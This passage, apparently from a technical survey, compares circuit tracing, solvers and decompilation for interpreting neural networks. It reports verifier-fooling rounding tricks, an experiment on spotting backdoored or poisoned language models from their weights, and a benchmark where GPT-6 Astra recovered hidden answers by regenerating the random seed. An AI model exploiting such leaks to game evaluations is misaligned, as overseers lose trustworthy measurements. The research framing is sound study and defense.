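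The problem is milder when an analyst proves that a recovered program equals the network, because the program must then reproduce any error in the network. But the analyst may still give the program the wrong name, as could easily happen with the uncorrected day-of-the-week network.

Rounding errors can undermine the proof itself. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) attacked a verifier, a program that proves properties of networks. The verifier had proved that no small change to certain images would alter a classifier's answer. Jia and Rinard dimmed each image until the verifier could only just prove this. They then took a changed image at the edge of the permitted range and randomly adjusted its pixels by less than a millionth, trying to make rounding errors alter the classifier's answer. They tested 64 images with each of five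 ways of computing the network's convolutions and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed that someone who writes the weights can exploit rounding much more thoroughly. They gave a classifier of handwritten digits an extra unit that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. The unit outputs 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic, and they used this difference to switch the classifier to wrong answers. One version recognised 98.11 per cent of the test digits in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 per cent in 32-bit arithmetic.

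Other versions detected the order of addition. On a graphics chip, one of them got nearly every digit wrong when given one image at a time and nearly every digit right when given ten. All eight verifiers in the study missed the precision trick and the hardest of the three order tricks, although that order trick never triggered in the eight computing environments that Szász and colleagues tried.

An analyst applying the float32 theorem would catch these tricks, because calculating M for every unit would show that the detecting unit's terms have a combined size of 2²⁵ + 1, about twice the limit. Jia and Rinard suggested a similar remedy, which is to restrict weights and values to multiples of fixed steps so that rounding can remove all numerical error. Most hard-coded networks already have this form.

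### Comparing block by block

Without further help, none of the five methods would work on a network that computes MD5. The network has far too many possible inputs and reachable states, and an SMT solver given the whole network and program at once would probably never finish. But proving that two implementations of MD5 are equivalent is much easier than inverting either of them.

A solver can compare a network with an MD5 program one step at a time, because both start from the same input and should hold the same values after every step. It can first prove that their registers agree after step 1, then treat those values as a new shared input to step 2, regardless of how they were computed. Continuing this way splits one enormous problem into 64 small ones. Inverting MD5 can't be split like this, because only the final hash is given and the solver has to find an input that satisfies all 64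 steps together.

Chip designers use SAT sweeping to check that an optimised circuit still computes the same function as the original. *Clausal Equivalence Sweeping* (Biere, Fazekas and colleagues, 2024) describes methods based on it as the state of the art. A program runs both circuits on random inputs and notes which internal values agree on all of them. It then works from the inputs towards the outputs, using a SAT solver to search for an input on which each matching pair would differ. If no such input exists, the program merges the two values, and later proofs can rely on their equality.

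Suppose we compare the fourteen-unit network that tests for a sum of 5 with a program that adds column by column. The unit c and the program's carry agree on all four combinations of a₀ and b₀, so they can be merged. The proof for the left column then involves only three bits, a₁, b₁ and the carry. The lookup version of the same network contains no carry, so comparing the program with that version would give few intermediate values to merge. Sweeping works best when the recovered program follows the same steps as the network.

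It can also get stuck on individual pairs. *Datapath Combinational Equivalence Checking With Hybrid Sweeping Engines and Parallelization* (2025) identifies parts of arithmetic circuits with dense chains of XORs as particularly difficult. If a solver treats intermediate values as free inputs, it may report a difference for a combination of values that never occurs. The analyst then has to prove that the combination cannot occur.

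Sweeping has already worked for MD5 in ordinary software. *Axe* (Smith, 2011) presents a tool that proves cryptographic programs equal to a mathematical specification. The tool writes out all the repetitions of a loop, simplifies the resulting formulas, and then sweeps and merges. Smith used it to verify Java code for MD5 on messages of 32, 512 and 4,096 bits. The tool also covered messages of any length, with proofs by induction and some hints from the user. According to Smith, sweeping succeeds on such code because intermediate values match between rounds. SAT attacks, by comparison, have inverted only 29 of MD5's 64 steps.

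*Logical Equivalence Checking of Crypto Block Functions* reports similar success with newer functions. Its tool proved 25 assembly-language implementations of ChaCha20, SHA-256 and SHA-3 correct. It also found errors in 25 of 28 faulty ones, while an SMT-based method found errors in 11.

Nobody appears to have published such a proof for the Jane Street network, but much of the preparation exists. Jane Street's *Can you reverse engineer our neural network* describes how Alex matched the network's units to MD5's variables, and a sweep would try to prove each matched pair equal. The proof would also have to show that every unit standing for a bit is always 0 or 1, which the length bug makes false for texts of 32 characters or more. It would compare the network with Rivest's MD5 for shorter texts and with Alex's modified version for longer ones, one length at a time. It would have to exclude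 texts that end in the character with code 0, because that character is the same input as the zeros that fill the unused inputs. The weights are whole numbers, so the proof would carry over to float32 if M stays within 2²⁴ for every unit in all 2,721 layers.

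## Circuit tracing compared with solvers and decompilation

An analyst must know which units to compare with which variables before proving, block by block, that a network matches a program. Alex worked this out for the Jane Street network by circuit tracing. Researchers can check the results of circuit tracing when they know the network's algorithm, which they rarely do for learned networks.

### Tracing the carry unit

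The network that tests whether two numbers from 0 to 3 add up to 5 has a unit c = ReLU(a₀ + b₀ − 1), which holds the carry. Suppose an analyst wants to find out what c does.

The analyst first runs the network on all sixteen inputs and records c, which is 1 for 1 + 1, 1 + 3, 3 + 1 and 3 + 3, and 0 otherwise. In those four sums both right-hand binary digits are 1, which suggests that c is the carry into the left column.

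To test this, the analyst runs the network on 2 + 3, where c is 0, but overwrites c with 1, its value for 1 + 1. The later layers then compute from the new value. Researchers call this activation patching. A carry adds 2 to the sum, so if the hypothesis is right, the sum becomes 7, or 111 in binary, and the network outputs 0 instead of 1.

The output is indeed 0, but the digits are 110. The unit for the right digit, s₀ = ReLU(k − 2c), also depends on c and has dropped from 1 to 0. The hypothesis was incomplete because c also clears the right digit when there is a carry, which an analyst would have missed by looking only at the output.

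The result also depends on which value replaces c:

| Value put in place of c | Inputs whose output changes |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 0.25, its average over the sixteen inputs | 2 + 2, from 0 to 0.5 |
| 1, its value for 1 + 1 | 2 + 3 and 3 + 2, from 1 to 0 |

If c is always 0, the right column keeps a count of 2 instead of carrying. Layer 4 adds up the weighted digits, so it still gets the correct total. Replacing c with zero therefore suggests that the unit does nothing, although it works as its designer intended. Researchers use all three kinds of replacement, and *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a toolkit for circuit analysis, warns that the choice of replacement can reverse the ranking of tracing methods.

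A solver would list 2 + 3 and 3 + 2 as the only inputs that produce output 1. It could also prove that c always equals a₀ AND b₀, or that fixing c at 0 never changes the output, but only if the analyst thought to pose that query. A decompiler that matches blocks against a library would recognise the adders and return a program that adds column by column and compares the result with 5.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, applies the same kind of swap to language models. A model adding 17 and 25 receives the carry from 30 + 47, which is 0, and should answer 32 instead of 42. In the best result, with Llama 3.1, 65 per cent of such swaps gave the predicted answer.

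### Trained networks with a known circuit

Tracr's compiled networks implement known algorithms, but their weights are mostly zeros, so a tracing method that works on them may fail on trained networks. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained the 86 transformers in *InterpBench* to contain circuits chosen in advance, 85 of them from Tracr programs.

They assigned each step of a program to a component of the new network and trained the network to meet three requirements at once. It had to give the right answers, swapping a value in an assigned component had to change the output just as it would in Tracr's network, and swapping a value anywhere else had to leave the output unchanged. Without the last requirement, components outside the intended circuit influenced the output.

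Gupta and colleagues then tested five automated tracing methods on 16 of the networks. ACDC works backwards from the output, replacing the value on one connection at a time and deleting the connection if the output hardly changes. Edge attribution patching (EAP) saves time by estimating the effect of every replacement at once from gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes. EAP-IG averages gradients over several points between two inputs. The other two are versions of subnetwork probing, which learns what parts of the network it can switch off.

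The usual score for these methods is the AUROC, the chance that a random connection from the true circuit ranks above a random one from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5. ACDC and EAP-IG scored highest, with no statistically significant difference between them. If we draw one ACDC score and one EAP score at random, ACDC's is higher about 91 per cent of the time. Gupta and colleagues also found that replacing values with zeros made some components outside the circuit look important, while swapping values or replacing them with averages did not.

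In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) reran these methods on a revised collection of networks. They dropped 48 of the original networks because their circuits duplicated those of eight others. They also tried to add networks for 30 new programs, but the networks for 21 of them didn't reproduce the program after training. The table shows medians over 16 test networks. For the last two columns, each method could list no more connections than the true circuit has.

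| Method | AUROC | Listed connections that are correct | True connections found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 71% | 56% |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 58% | 58% |
| EAP | 0.960 | 60% | 59% |

The method misses about four in ten of the true connections despite an AUROC of 0.975, because true connections are rare. If 15 of 260 connections are real, an average of about six false connections rank above each real one at that AUROC, which is enough to fill much of the top 15.

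Tan and colleagues also trained a network to predict circuits from examples. It scored 0.946 when they compared all methods at ten fixed circuit sizes, slightly ahead of ACDC. But it found only 46 per cent of the true connections when it could select no more connections than the true circuit contains. A method can preserve a network's behaviour well without finding the known circuit. Subnetwork probing preserved behaviour better than their network did, but its component-level version was worse at finding the right connections.

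Testing every connection exactly doesn't guarantee finding the right circuit. On a network with one known circuit, Mueller and colleagues got a score of 0.81 with the best approximate method but only 0.28 with exact patching of each connection, which was below the 0.44 for a random ranking. They used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow, which may explain part of the gap. Exact patching also tests each connection separately, so if two connections carry the same information, removing either one changes nothing and both appear useless.

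### Stephen Casper's two challenges

In 2023 the researcher Stephen Casper published two trained networks and challenged others to work out the rules he had used to label their training data. Researchers used circuit tracing to find the first network's rule and to propose a disputed answer for the second.

The first network sorts images of handwritten digits into two classes. Casper supplied an image of a 1 as a hint. Two researchers plotted the values of a 200-unit layer in two dimensions and found that the images lay along the arms of a V. The hint image was at the far end of one arm, and by trial and error they found that an inverted-colour copy of it was at the end of the other.

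The rule they proposed puts an image in one class if it strongly resembles either the 1 or its inverse, and in the other class if it falls in between. The rule matched the network on 96.2 per cent of images, and Casper confirmed it was correct. As with MD5, the researchers found the rule by guessing a function and comparing it with the network.

They then tested their account of the mechanism, in which 48 units detect the 1, 31 detect its inverse, and 121 do nothing. Setting the detectors to zero gave misleading results, because the inverse detectors are not at zero when they detect nothing. Setting each unit to its lowest recorded value worked much better. Without the inverse detectors, accuracy fell to chance on images that resembled the inverse and barely changed on the others.

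The second network, a small transformer, takes two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and outputs one of two labels. The same two researchers argued that it had learned to label each pair by interpolating from nearby training examples, so there was no simple program to recover. Casper accepted this as a solution, with a qualification.

Another analyst later disagreed. In a grid that shows the labels as red or blue, with a row for each value of the first number, every row follows one of six patterns, such as all red, or blue then red. The analyst found groups of units that colour a row from the left, from the right or all the way across. Four of the 1,024 units in one layer were enough to reproduce 98.7 per cent of the network's labels.

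The analyst also wrote weights by hand that implement this method and reproduce Casper's rule perfectly. This shows that the method works, but not that the trained network uses it. Casper found the new account compelling and noted how different the two pictures were. He also pointed out that the account didn't explain why the network's mistakes cluster along the curved boundaries between the colours.

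### Four conditions for a valid interpretation

Disputes like this are hard to settle without an agreed test. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver*, proposed one. They split the network and the proposed program into the same number of steps and define how to translate between the network's numbers and the program's symbols. The program must then meet four conditions:

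1. If both run up to any given step, their translated values agree.
2. If a single step of the program receives the network's own values, its result agrees with the network's.
3. If the program replaces everything up to a given step, the network's final output stays the same.
4. If the program replaces only one step, the final output stays the same.

Each condition must hold with probability at least 1 − ε on inputs drawn from a chosen distribution, and the analyst estimates ε by sampling. Errors can build up across steps, so checking each step separately isn't enough. If each of ten steps is wrong on 1 per cent of inputs, the whole program could be wrong on as many as 10 per cent. Palumbo and colleagues point out that a well-known analysis of a network that had learned modular addition supplied evidence only for conditions 2 and 4.

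They applied the test to a two-layer transformer trained on 2-SAT, the version of SAT with two literals per clause. The model correctly decided whether all the clauses could be true together for 99.76 per cent of formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables. Their analysis indicates that the model first groups the symbols into clauses and then tries out assignments. Five variables allow only 32 assignments, so the model could manage without the fast algorithms that exist for 2-SAT.

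If ε is zero and the check covers every allowed input, meeting the first condition amounts to the block-by-block equivalence proof described in the previous section.

### Circuits with guarantees

A solver can also check the results of tracing. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, find circuits in image classifiers by trying to delete parts one at a time, setting each to zero. A conventional method keeps a deletion if the remaining circuit still agrees with the network on some sample images. Hadad and colleagues keep it only if a verifier proves that the circuit's output stays within a set tolerance of the network's for every image in a small range around the samples.

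They then measured how many of the conventional circuits also met this standard:

| Images | Conventional circuits that meet the standard | Average time, conventional | Average time, with proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small colour photographs | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 50 min |
| Handwritten digits | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 10 min |
| Traffic signs | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 17 min |
| Aircraft taxiing | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 3 min |

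All the circuits found with proof meet the standard by construction, and they are only slightly larger than those found without proof. On handwritten digits, for example, they average 15.8 units instead of 12.6. The verifier is the bottleneck, because current verifiers can't handle the largest models.

Hadad and colleagues also show that deleting parts one at a time can leave useless ones behind. In their example, a network XORs the outputs of six parts, which compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ XOR x₂, x₁ XOR x₂, and 0. The pairs cancel, so the network outputs x₂. A search could stop at the circuit x₂, x₁, x₁ because removing any one part changes the output, even though removing both copies of x₁ would not. The network also has two correct circuits with no parts in common, since x₂ alone gives the right output and so does x₁ combined with x₁ XOR x₂. Even after proving that a circuit is sufficient, a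 researcher still has to work out what it computes.

Solvers can help choose a circuit as well as check it. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition entry that scored connections by tracing and then selected the circuit with an integer program. It came close to the best earlier methods in eight of nine cases and did far worse in the ninth. The competing team also changed two other steps, so the results don't show how much the integer program helped.

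### The three approaches on the five questions

| | Circuit tracing | Constraint solving | Decompilation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | gives clues, but the analyst supplies the function | tests a proposed function | gives a program, which may still need a name |
| Location | main result, though often not unique | proves what a chosen unit computes | yes, if the program follows the network's steps |
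| Inversion | only indirectly | yes, unless the search is too hard | only if the program is easy to invert |
| Prediction | good where the mechanism is clear | exact, one question at a time | run the program |
| Proof | none, unless the tests cover every input | yes, on a stated domain | none without a separate check |
| Cost | seconds if automated, days by hand | under a second to never finishing | minutes, plus building or training the decompiler |
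| Assumptions | the test inputs and replacement values are suitable | the domain and the arithmetic are right | familiar blocks, a known compiler or labelled inputs |
| Typical error | missing a backup path or a unit's second role | no answer, or a proof for the wrong domain | a plausible program that is wrong on some inputs |

### Whether constraints beat tracing by hand

Constraint methods are most useful when errors are rare. A solver proved the chess network correct on far more positions than anyone could test, and the verifier used by Hadad and colleagues found failures in circuits that had passed their sample tests. Both problems were of a kind that the tools could solve.

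The Jane Street puzzle shows that this advantage isn't general. Jane Street wanted to force people to use mechanistic interpretability tools, but neither tracing by hand nor the solvers led Alex to MD5. He identified it by a guess and a comparison.

Tracing located the bug in the length. A solver could also have found it by comparing the network with MD5 step by step, but only after Alex knew the function was MD5 and had used tracing to match MD5's variables to the network's units.

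### Whether only tracing gives understanding

A solver's answer can be correct and still explain very little. For the small adder, the answer is a list of two inputs, which doesn't show that the network performs addition. The proof for a large network may run to millions of steps, too many for anyone to read. Alex's tracing, by contrast, explained why long texts gave the wrong hash.

The best argument for solvers is that an explanation from circuit tracing can be convincing and still be wrong. Casper's second challenge produced two very different accounts of one network, and even the best automated methods missed about 40% of the connections in circuits that researchers had built themselves. A solver can rule out a false account by finding an input that contradicts it. It can also reveal things that tracing might miss, such as that the small adder never needs its carry unit to get the right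 answer.

Tracing is therefore better at suggesting an explanation, but solvers also help an analyst understand the mechanism. The analyst has to supply the hypothesis, such as that c always equals a₀ AND b₀. If the solver proves it, the analyst has learned something about the mechanism that holds for every allowed input.

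## How the same methods fare on learned weights

Exact reductions, decompilers and proofs work well on written networks because those networks usually have four properties: their weights and values are whole numbers or short fractions, each result depends on few units, the network can reach only a limited number of states, and a single program describes its behaviour on all inputs. Ordinary training doesn't enforce any of these properties, although some learned networks have one or more of them.

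Learned weights are rarely whole numbers, but some exact numbers can survive training because an optimiser may leave part of the initial random weights unchanged. While building their benchmark, WEBench, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani found that these unchanged weights can reveal the hidden answers. In early versions of five task families, GPT-6 Astra tried to use them to recover the seed that had started the random-number generator, and succeeded in 15 of 25 attempts. In one case it solved 19,968 independent equations over single bits, regenerated the initial weights and read off the hidden answers. The reasoning was exact, but it was about the generator rather than anything the network had learned. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani discarded these attempts and rebuilt the tasks.

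Learned networks also tend to use most of their units. Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam found no removable units in digit classifiers they had trained in the ordinary way. A network that reads letters or whole numbers can settle into a small set of distinct states, but one that reads photographs has no such set to list. Some learned networks may follow no short program at all. Two researchers argued this about Casper's second network, which seemed to interpolate between its training examples.

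### Written and learned weights in WEBench

WEBench has 210 tasks in 56 families, covering ten kinds of operation such as building, repairing, compressing, merging and verifying networks. Within a family, the tasks usually get harder one step at a time, for example through a tighter size limit. Each attempt starts a new conversation. The solver receives the task and any weights it needs, can write Python programs, and may run a network at most 50 times. It may not train anything or fit its answer to a network's outputs.

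The networks are small, so their size can't explain a failure. The learned ones have at most about 400,000 weights and were trained on pet photographs, handwritten digits or simulations. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani counted a miss as a failure only if a permitted method had been shown to solve the same instance.

Astra passed 1,218 of the 1,461 scored instances, or 83 per cent. Including another 149 misses that didn't meet the condition for a failure would lower the figure to 76 per cent. It passed all 478 instances in which a program had written the weights. Of its 243 failures, 241 involved learned weights. In the other two, it had to write a photo classifier given only the names of the classes.

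It would be natural to conclude that learning makes weights hard to work with, but most of the failures share a second feature. In 228 of them, the correct answer depended on real data that Astra never received, such as hidden photographs. The failure rates separate the two features as far as the benchmark allows:

| | Answer doesn't depend on unseen data | Answer depends on unseen data |
|---|---|---|
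| Written weights | 0% | no such tasks |
| Learned weights | 6% | 31% |

The table leaves out the photo classifiers that Astra wrote from scratch. The 95 per cent interval is 1 to 12 for the 6 per cent figure and 18 to 45 for the 31 per cent figure. Learned weights alone were therefore associated with few failures. Six families could reasonably be grouped differently, and moving all six leaves only two failures that don't depend on unseen data. One cell is empty because WEBench has no tasks that combine written weights with unseen data, so nobody can tell from WEBench how much of the 31 per cent is due to the data alone.

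Many of the failures came from an assumption that Astra hadn't checked. In one family, it had to rewrite the last layer of a classifier so that two similar breeds became one class, and it averaged the two breeds' weights. Suppose the layer has two input features, and the weights are 2 and 0 for breed A and 0 and 2 for breed B. A photograph of breed A with features 5 and 1 originally scores 10 for A and 2 for B. The averaged weights, 1 and 1, give only 6, so a third breed that scores 8 now wins. Taking the larger weight for each feature gives 2 and 2, and a score of 12. Because the features are never negative, the merged class then never scores below either original breed.

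On the version with ten merged classes, Astra used an average or something close to it in all ten attempts, and none passed. The rule with the larger weights passes on eight of those ten networks. When Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani added one sentence to the task, stating that the features are never negative, Astra found the rule by itself and also passed eight.

Astra could sometimes recover what it needed to know about the missing data from the weights. In another family, a camera fault deletes some of the colour values in every small block of a photograph, and the solver must adapt a classifier without seeing any photographs. The classifier contained a normalisation layer, which stores how much the output of each of 96 filters had varied during training. For a filter that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, that variance is

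w₁²·Var(x₁) + 2w₁w₂·Cov(x₁, x₂) + w₂²·Var(x₂).

The weights are known, so each stored variance gives a linear equation in the covariances of the colour values. Astra solved the 96 equations, worked out the best linear estimate of the deleted values from the remaining ones, and wrote it into the first layer. This solution passed 49 of 50 instances.

Seven other models then attempted 30 instances from ten tasks, chosen because Astra had done worst on them. The commercial models differed only on the learned weights:

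| Model | Written weights (of 9) | Unseen photographs (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 9 | 1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 9 | 4 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 9 | 4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 | 8 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 9 | 14 |

GPT-6.2 Astra passed 29 of the 30 instances overall. Choosing instances that the first Astra had failed exaggerates the newer model's lead, since the first Astra passed 59 per cent of all scored instances in the same ten tasks. But the result shows that the photograph tasks could be solved under the rules, and that the earlier failures were due more to the first Astra's choice of method than to a barrier in the weights. Three models with openly available weights did badly on both written and learned weights, passing only 3 of 27 attempts on the written ones.

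### Programs recovered from trained networks

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents an early automatic method for turning trained networks into readable programs. The researchers trained small recurrent networks on tasks with lists of bits or whole numbers, such as adding two binary numbers. For each task, they searched for the smallest network that got every test example right, and they dropped the task if none did.

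The trained weights looked random. Michaud and colleagues replaced the hidden values h with Ah, for a suitable matrix A, and adjusted the weights to compensate. This generalizes the rescaling described earlier and also leaves the output unchanged. Many weights were then close to whole numbers, and Michaud and colleagues rounded any within 0.01 of one.

They then looked for distinct states. In the network that adds binary numbers, about 10,000 recorded hidden states formed four tight clusters, one for each combination of output digit and carry. In other networks, the states lay on a grid. A one-dimensional example is 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. These values are 1.5 times 1, 2, 4 and 5, plus 0.2, so the network in effect stores whole numbers. Once the states are labelled, the network can be written as a lookup table, and a search for short formulas that fit the table produces a Python program.

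Michaud and colleagues' method solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which saw only examples of inputs and outputs, solved 30. The method solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo failed, and failed 11 that GPT-4 Turbo solved. Training can therefore produce distinct states without being designed to. But such states are most likely in networks like these, which were the smallest that worked and had perfect accuracy on tasks about whole numbers.

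In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) applied a different method to small transformers they had trained in the standard way. Earlier RASP decompilers, such as Thurnherr and Riesen's, worked on networks compiled by Tracr.

The method first rewrites the whole transformer as a program in a dialect of RASP, with a separate variable for every path that information can take through the layers. To do this, it replaces layer normalisation, a step that rescales the values at each position, with a fixed linear formula. The program is exact if that replacement is exact, but it is unreadable. On the task of finding the most frequent character in a text, the program was 56 lines long for a one-layer network and 16,201,616 lines long for a four-layer network.

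The second step cuts every part whose removal hardly changes the output, without writing out the full program, and replaces the remaining matrices with standard operations where possible. For both networks, the result was the same kind of three-line program, which computes each character's share of the text and picks the largest.

Huang and colleagues trained the networks on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of 51 to 150. They expected to find short programs only in networks that still worked on the longer inputs, and the results fit this:

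| | Decompiled, where the network handled longer inputs | Decompiled, where it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 of 8 | 0 of 3 |
| Formal languages | 9 of 14 | 0 of 3 |

A formal language is a set of strings that follow exact rules, for example brackets nested at most four deep. In the program for that language, the network computes the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the marker at the start of the text. It allows another opening bracket only if

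share of opening − share of closing < 4 · share of the marker.

The marker occurs exactly once, so this means fewer than four brackets are open. The Tracr compiler also counts with a start marker, so training produced much the same method that people had designed by hand.

Huang and colleagues counted a program as successful if its predictions matched the network's on at least 90 per cent of random inputs. A person can learn a lot about a mechanism from such a program, but it is far from a certificate and could easily miss a password check. The failures are also hard to interpret. Huang and colleagues suggest that networks that can't handle longer inputs contain no short program to find. That is plausible, but their method also failed on five languages where the network did handle longer inputs, and it failed on brackets nested three deep because the linear replacement for layer normalisation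 didn't work.

### A network with 432 weights

*AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) presents a set of trained networks, with between 8 and 1,408 weights, that the Alignment Research Center had been studying. The largest network the group believes it more or less fully understands has 32 weights. The next largest it has worked on seriously has 432, and the group has not managed to understand it so far. By contrast, language models decompiled Astra's Breakout network, which has 20,486 weights, in a few minutes.

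The group has worked mostly on recurrent ReLU networks that read a list of numbers and give the position of the second largest. A network with d hidden units that reads n numbers has d + d² + dn weights, which is 32 for d = 4 and n = 3, and 432 for d = 16 and n = 10.

Parts of the 432-weight network are easy to read. Two of its sixteen units nearly form a separate circuit. With its weights rounded, and x as the next number in the list, the circuit follows these rules:

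- p becomes ReLU(p + q)
- q becomes ReLU(x − p − q)

The sum p + q is always the largest number so far, or zero if none has been positive. For the list 3, 1, 5, the pair (p, q) starts at (0, 0) and becomes (0, 3), (3, 0) and then (3, 2), so the sum is 3, 3 and then 5. Three more units use this pair to hold related maximums. The group used the same idea to write a network by hand that is right 99 per cent of the time, but it needs 22 hidden units. The trained network is right 95.3 per cent of the time, and nobody has derived that figure from its weights.

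Hilton uses "explanation" to mean a deduction of the network's accuracy from its weights, without trying sample inputs. Ideally, the deduced figure should be at least as close as random sampling would get with the same amount of computing. This is a much stricter standard than the one the Breakout programs met. Those programs reproduce the network's moves, but no one had to deduce why the moves score about 500 points.

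Solvers don't offer an easy way round the difficulty. A solver could search for a list that the 432-weight network gets wrong, but random trials would also find one quickly. Finding one wouldn't give the network's accuracy, which depends on how many lists it gets wrong. The inputs are real numbers, so there are no distinct states to count, and the sixteen units can be on or off in up to 2¹⁶⁰ combinations over ten steps. In the August 2026 talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton still described such networks as "remarkably challenging to fully interpret".

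### Language models as readers of trained weights

Language models can often identify what a small trained network does from its weights. Goworek and colleagues showed Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of four networks trained to play simple video games, and both models identified the right game in all twelve attempts. When the researchers shuffled the weights, both models' accuracy fell to chance.

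The first layer reveals much of this, as Goedecke noted. Three lines of Python turn it into a picture of the game board, from which a person could guess most of the games. The picture appears because training affects the weights unevenly. If an input is always zero during training, the loss gradient for its weights is also zero. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that with several standard optimisers these weights end up as a fixed multiple of their initial values, whatever the training data. The other weights grow, so the first layer shows where each kind of object appeared during training.

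Goworek and colleagues then trained networks on three games that weren't in the original experiment. Astra again identified where things were on the board but mostly missed the rules. In a version of Whac-A-Mole, it found all nine holes and named the game in each of three runs. But it inferred that the player catches a mole by stepping on it, when the player has to stand still to hit it. In a game where an asteroid falls towards a spaceship that shoots at it, Astra never identified the ship as the source of the shots, and it called the game Frogger.

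*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) reports a similar split in image classifiers. Ahmed gave Opus each network's roughly 125,000 weights as text, without tools. Opus was good at local arithmetic. Normalisation layers keep a running variance that starts at 1 and, with the usual settings, retains nine-tenths of its old value at each training step. Opus correctly inferred from values near 0.9³ = 0.729 that one network had trained for about three steps.

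Opus was much worse at working out what the outputs meant. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, has four vehicle classes and six animal classes in a fixed order. When Ahmed changed the order of the outputs, Opus still found the two groups in their new places, but it named the classes by the usual order, and all nine pairs that it interpreted were wrong. It also mistook a network that classifies satellite images with 99.57 per cent accuracy for one that recognises animals, and identified the output for trees as "frog". Ahmed ran most of these tests only once. Following 125,000 weights by hand may also be too much for any reader, so a model with tools could do better.

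Finding hidden behaviour is harder still. Goworek and colleagues trained pairs of language models with 190 million weights each. One model in each pair had learned to write gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. Astra, which could read the weights but not run code, had to pick out the poisoned model:

| What Astra had to find | Correct |
|---|---|
| Model poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 |
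| Model poisoned at the end of training | 7 of 10 |
| Add-on weights that make a model lie or run a scam | 23 of 32 |
| Add-on weights with a hidden trigger | 30 of 64 |

Random guessing would be right half the time, so only the first and third results are clearly better than chance. Astra never found the keyword or described the malicious behaviour. In the first test, it noticed that some rarely used symbols had trained weights in one model and looked untouched in the other. It took them for the trigger, but they probably came from the gibberish.

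Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, cover a wider range, with 42 tasks on networks from 2,000 to 7 billion weights. Scores run from 0 to 1:

| Kind of task | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Reading weights | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Writing networks from scratch | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Repairing networks | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Telling impossible edits from difficult ones | 0.49 | 0.26 |
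| Compressing without data | 0.21 | 0.22 |

Sol attempted only 9 of the 13 repair tasks, and Opus's 0.49 on impossible edits is about what guessing would give. Marasini and colleagues scored every run that their automatic checks flagged for possible rule-breaking as 0, so the true scores may be higher. The weak results on repair and compression may share WEBench's confound, so they may not be further evidence that the methods do poorly on learned weights. For half of the 42 tasks, the reference solution relies on access that the models didn't have, such as the ability to fit weights to sample prompts.

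### Functions that training doesn't find

Written and learned networks also tend to compute different functions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained networks with the same layout as their written ones, and tuned the training settings for each task. They also tried four times the width:

| Task | Written network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Card-number checksum | 100% | 49–51% (chance is 50%) |
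| Day of the week, centuries not in the training data | 100% | 1–15% (chance is 14%) |
| Roman numerals from 1,000, after training on 1 to 999 | 100% | 0% |
| Mazes of 30 × 30 cells, after training on smaller ones | 100% | under 0.2% |
| Whether a chess king is in check | 100% | 89% |
| Whether a filled Sudoku is valid | 100% | 100% |

The comparison is uneven because the language model that wrote the networks was given the rules, while the optimiser had only examples. In several rows, the training examples didn't contain enough information to determine the rules. For example, the dates from 1900 to 2099 don't determine the weekdays of other centuries.

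The checksum is different because training failed even with ten million examples from the same range as the test. A card number is valid if its Luhn total is divisible by 10. For any fifteen of the sixteen digits, each of the ten possible values of the remaining digit gives a different remainder, and exactly one makes the number valid. Fifteen digits therefore don't indicate whether the number is valid. A network that uses only some of the digits does no better than guessing, so the optimiser can't improve its performance by learning the digits gradually.

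Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove a theorem to this effect about a family of checksums that differ in which positions they double. For random digits, the gradient, which the optimiser uses to change the weights, is almost the same for every member of the family, and the differences shrink exponentially as the number gets longer. The theorem concerns telling the members apart, so it is consistent with the failure on Luhn but doesn't strictly imply it. Such explanations also need testing, since the same group had conjectured a reason why training couldn't find the Sudoku rule and withdrew it when better settings produced perfect networks.

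An MD5 network would probably be even harder to train from examples, since a good hash function gives no partial clues about its output either. So an analyst is unlikely to find a hash function in a learned network unless someone put it there.

Training has just as strong an advantage for some functions. When Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write networks that recognise handwritten digits, the networks were right 50 per cent of the time on average. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gives 82 per cent, and a trained network of the same layout reached 97 per cent. Experiments that compare written with learned weights therefore often compare exact rules with fuzzy ones as well, so it is hard to tell which difference matters.

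### Networks that are partly written and partly learned

Gupta and colleagues built InterpBench by training networks to keep a compiled program while their weights come to resemble ordinary learned ones. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* uses the same technique to test a method for checking whether two networks run the same program without identifying the program.

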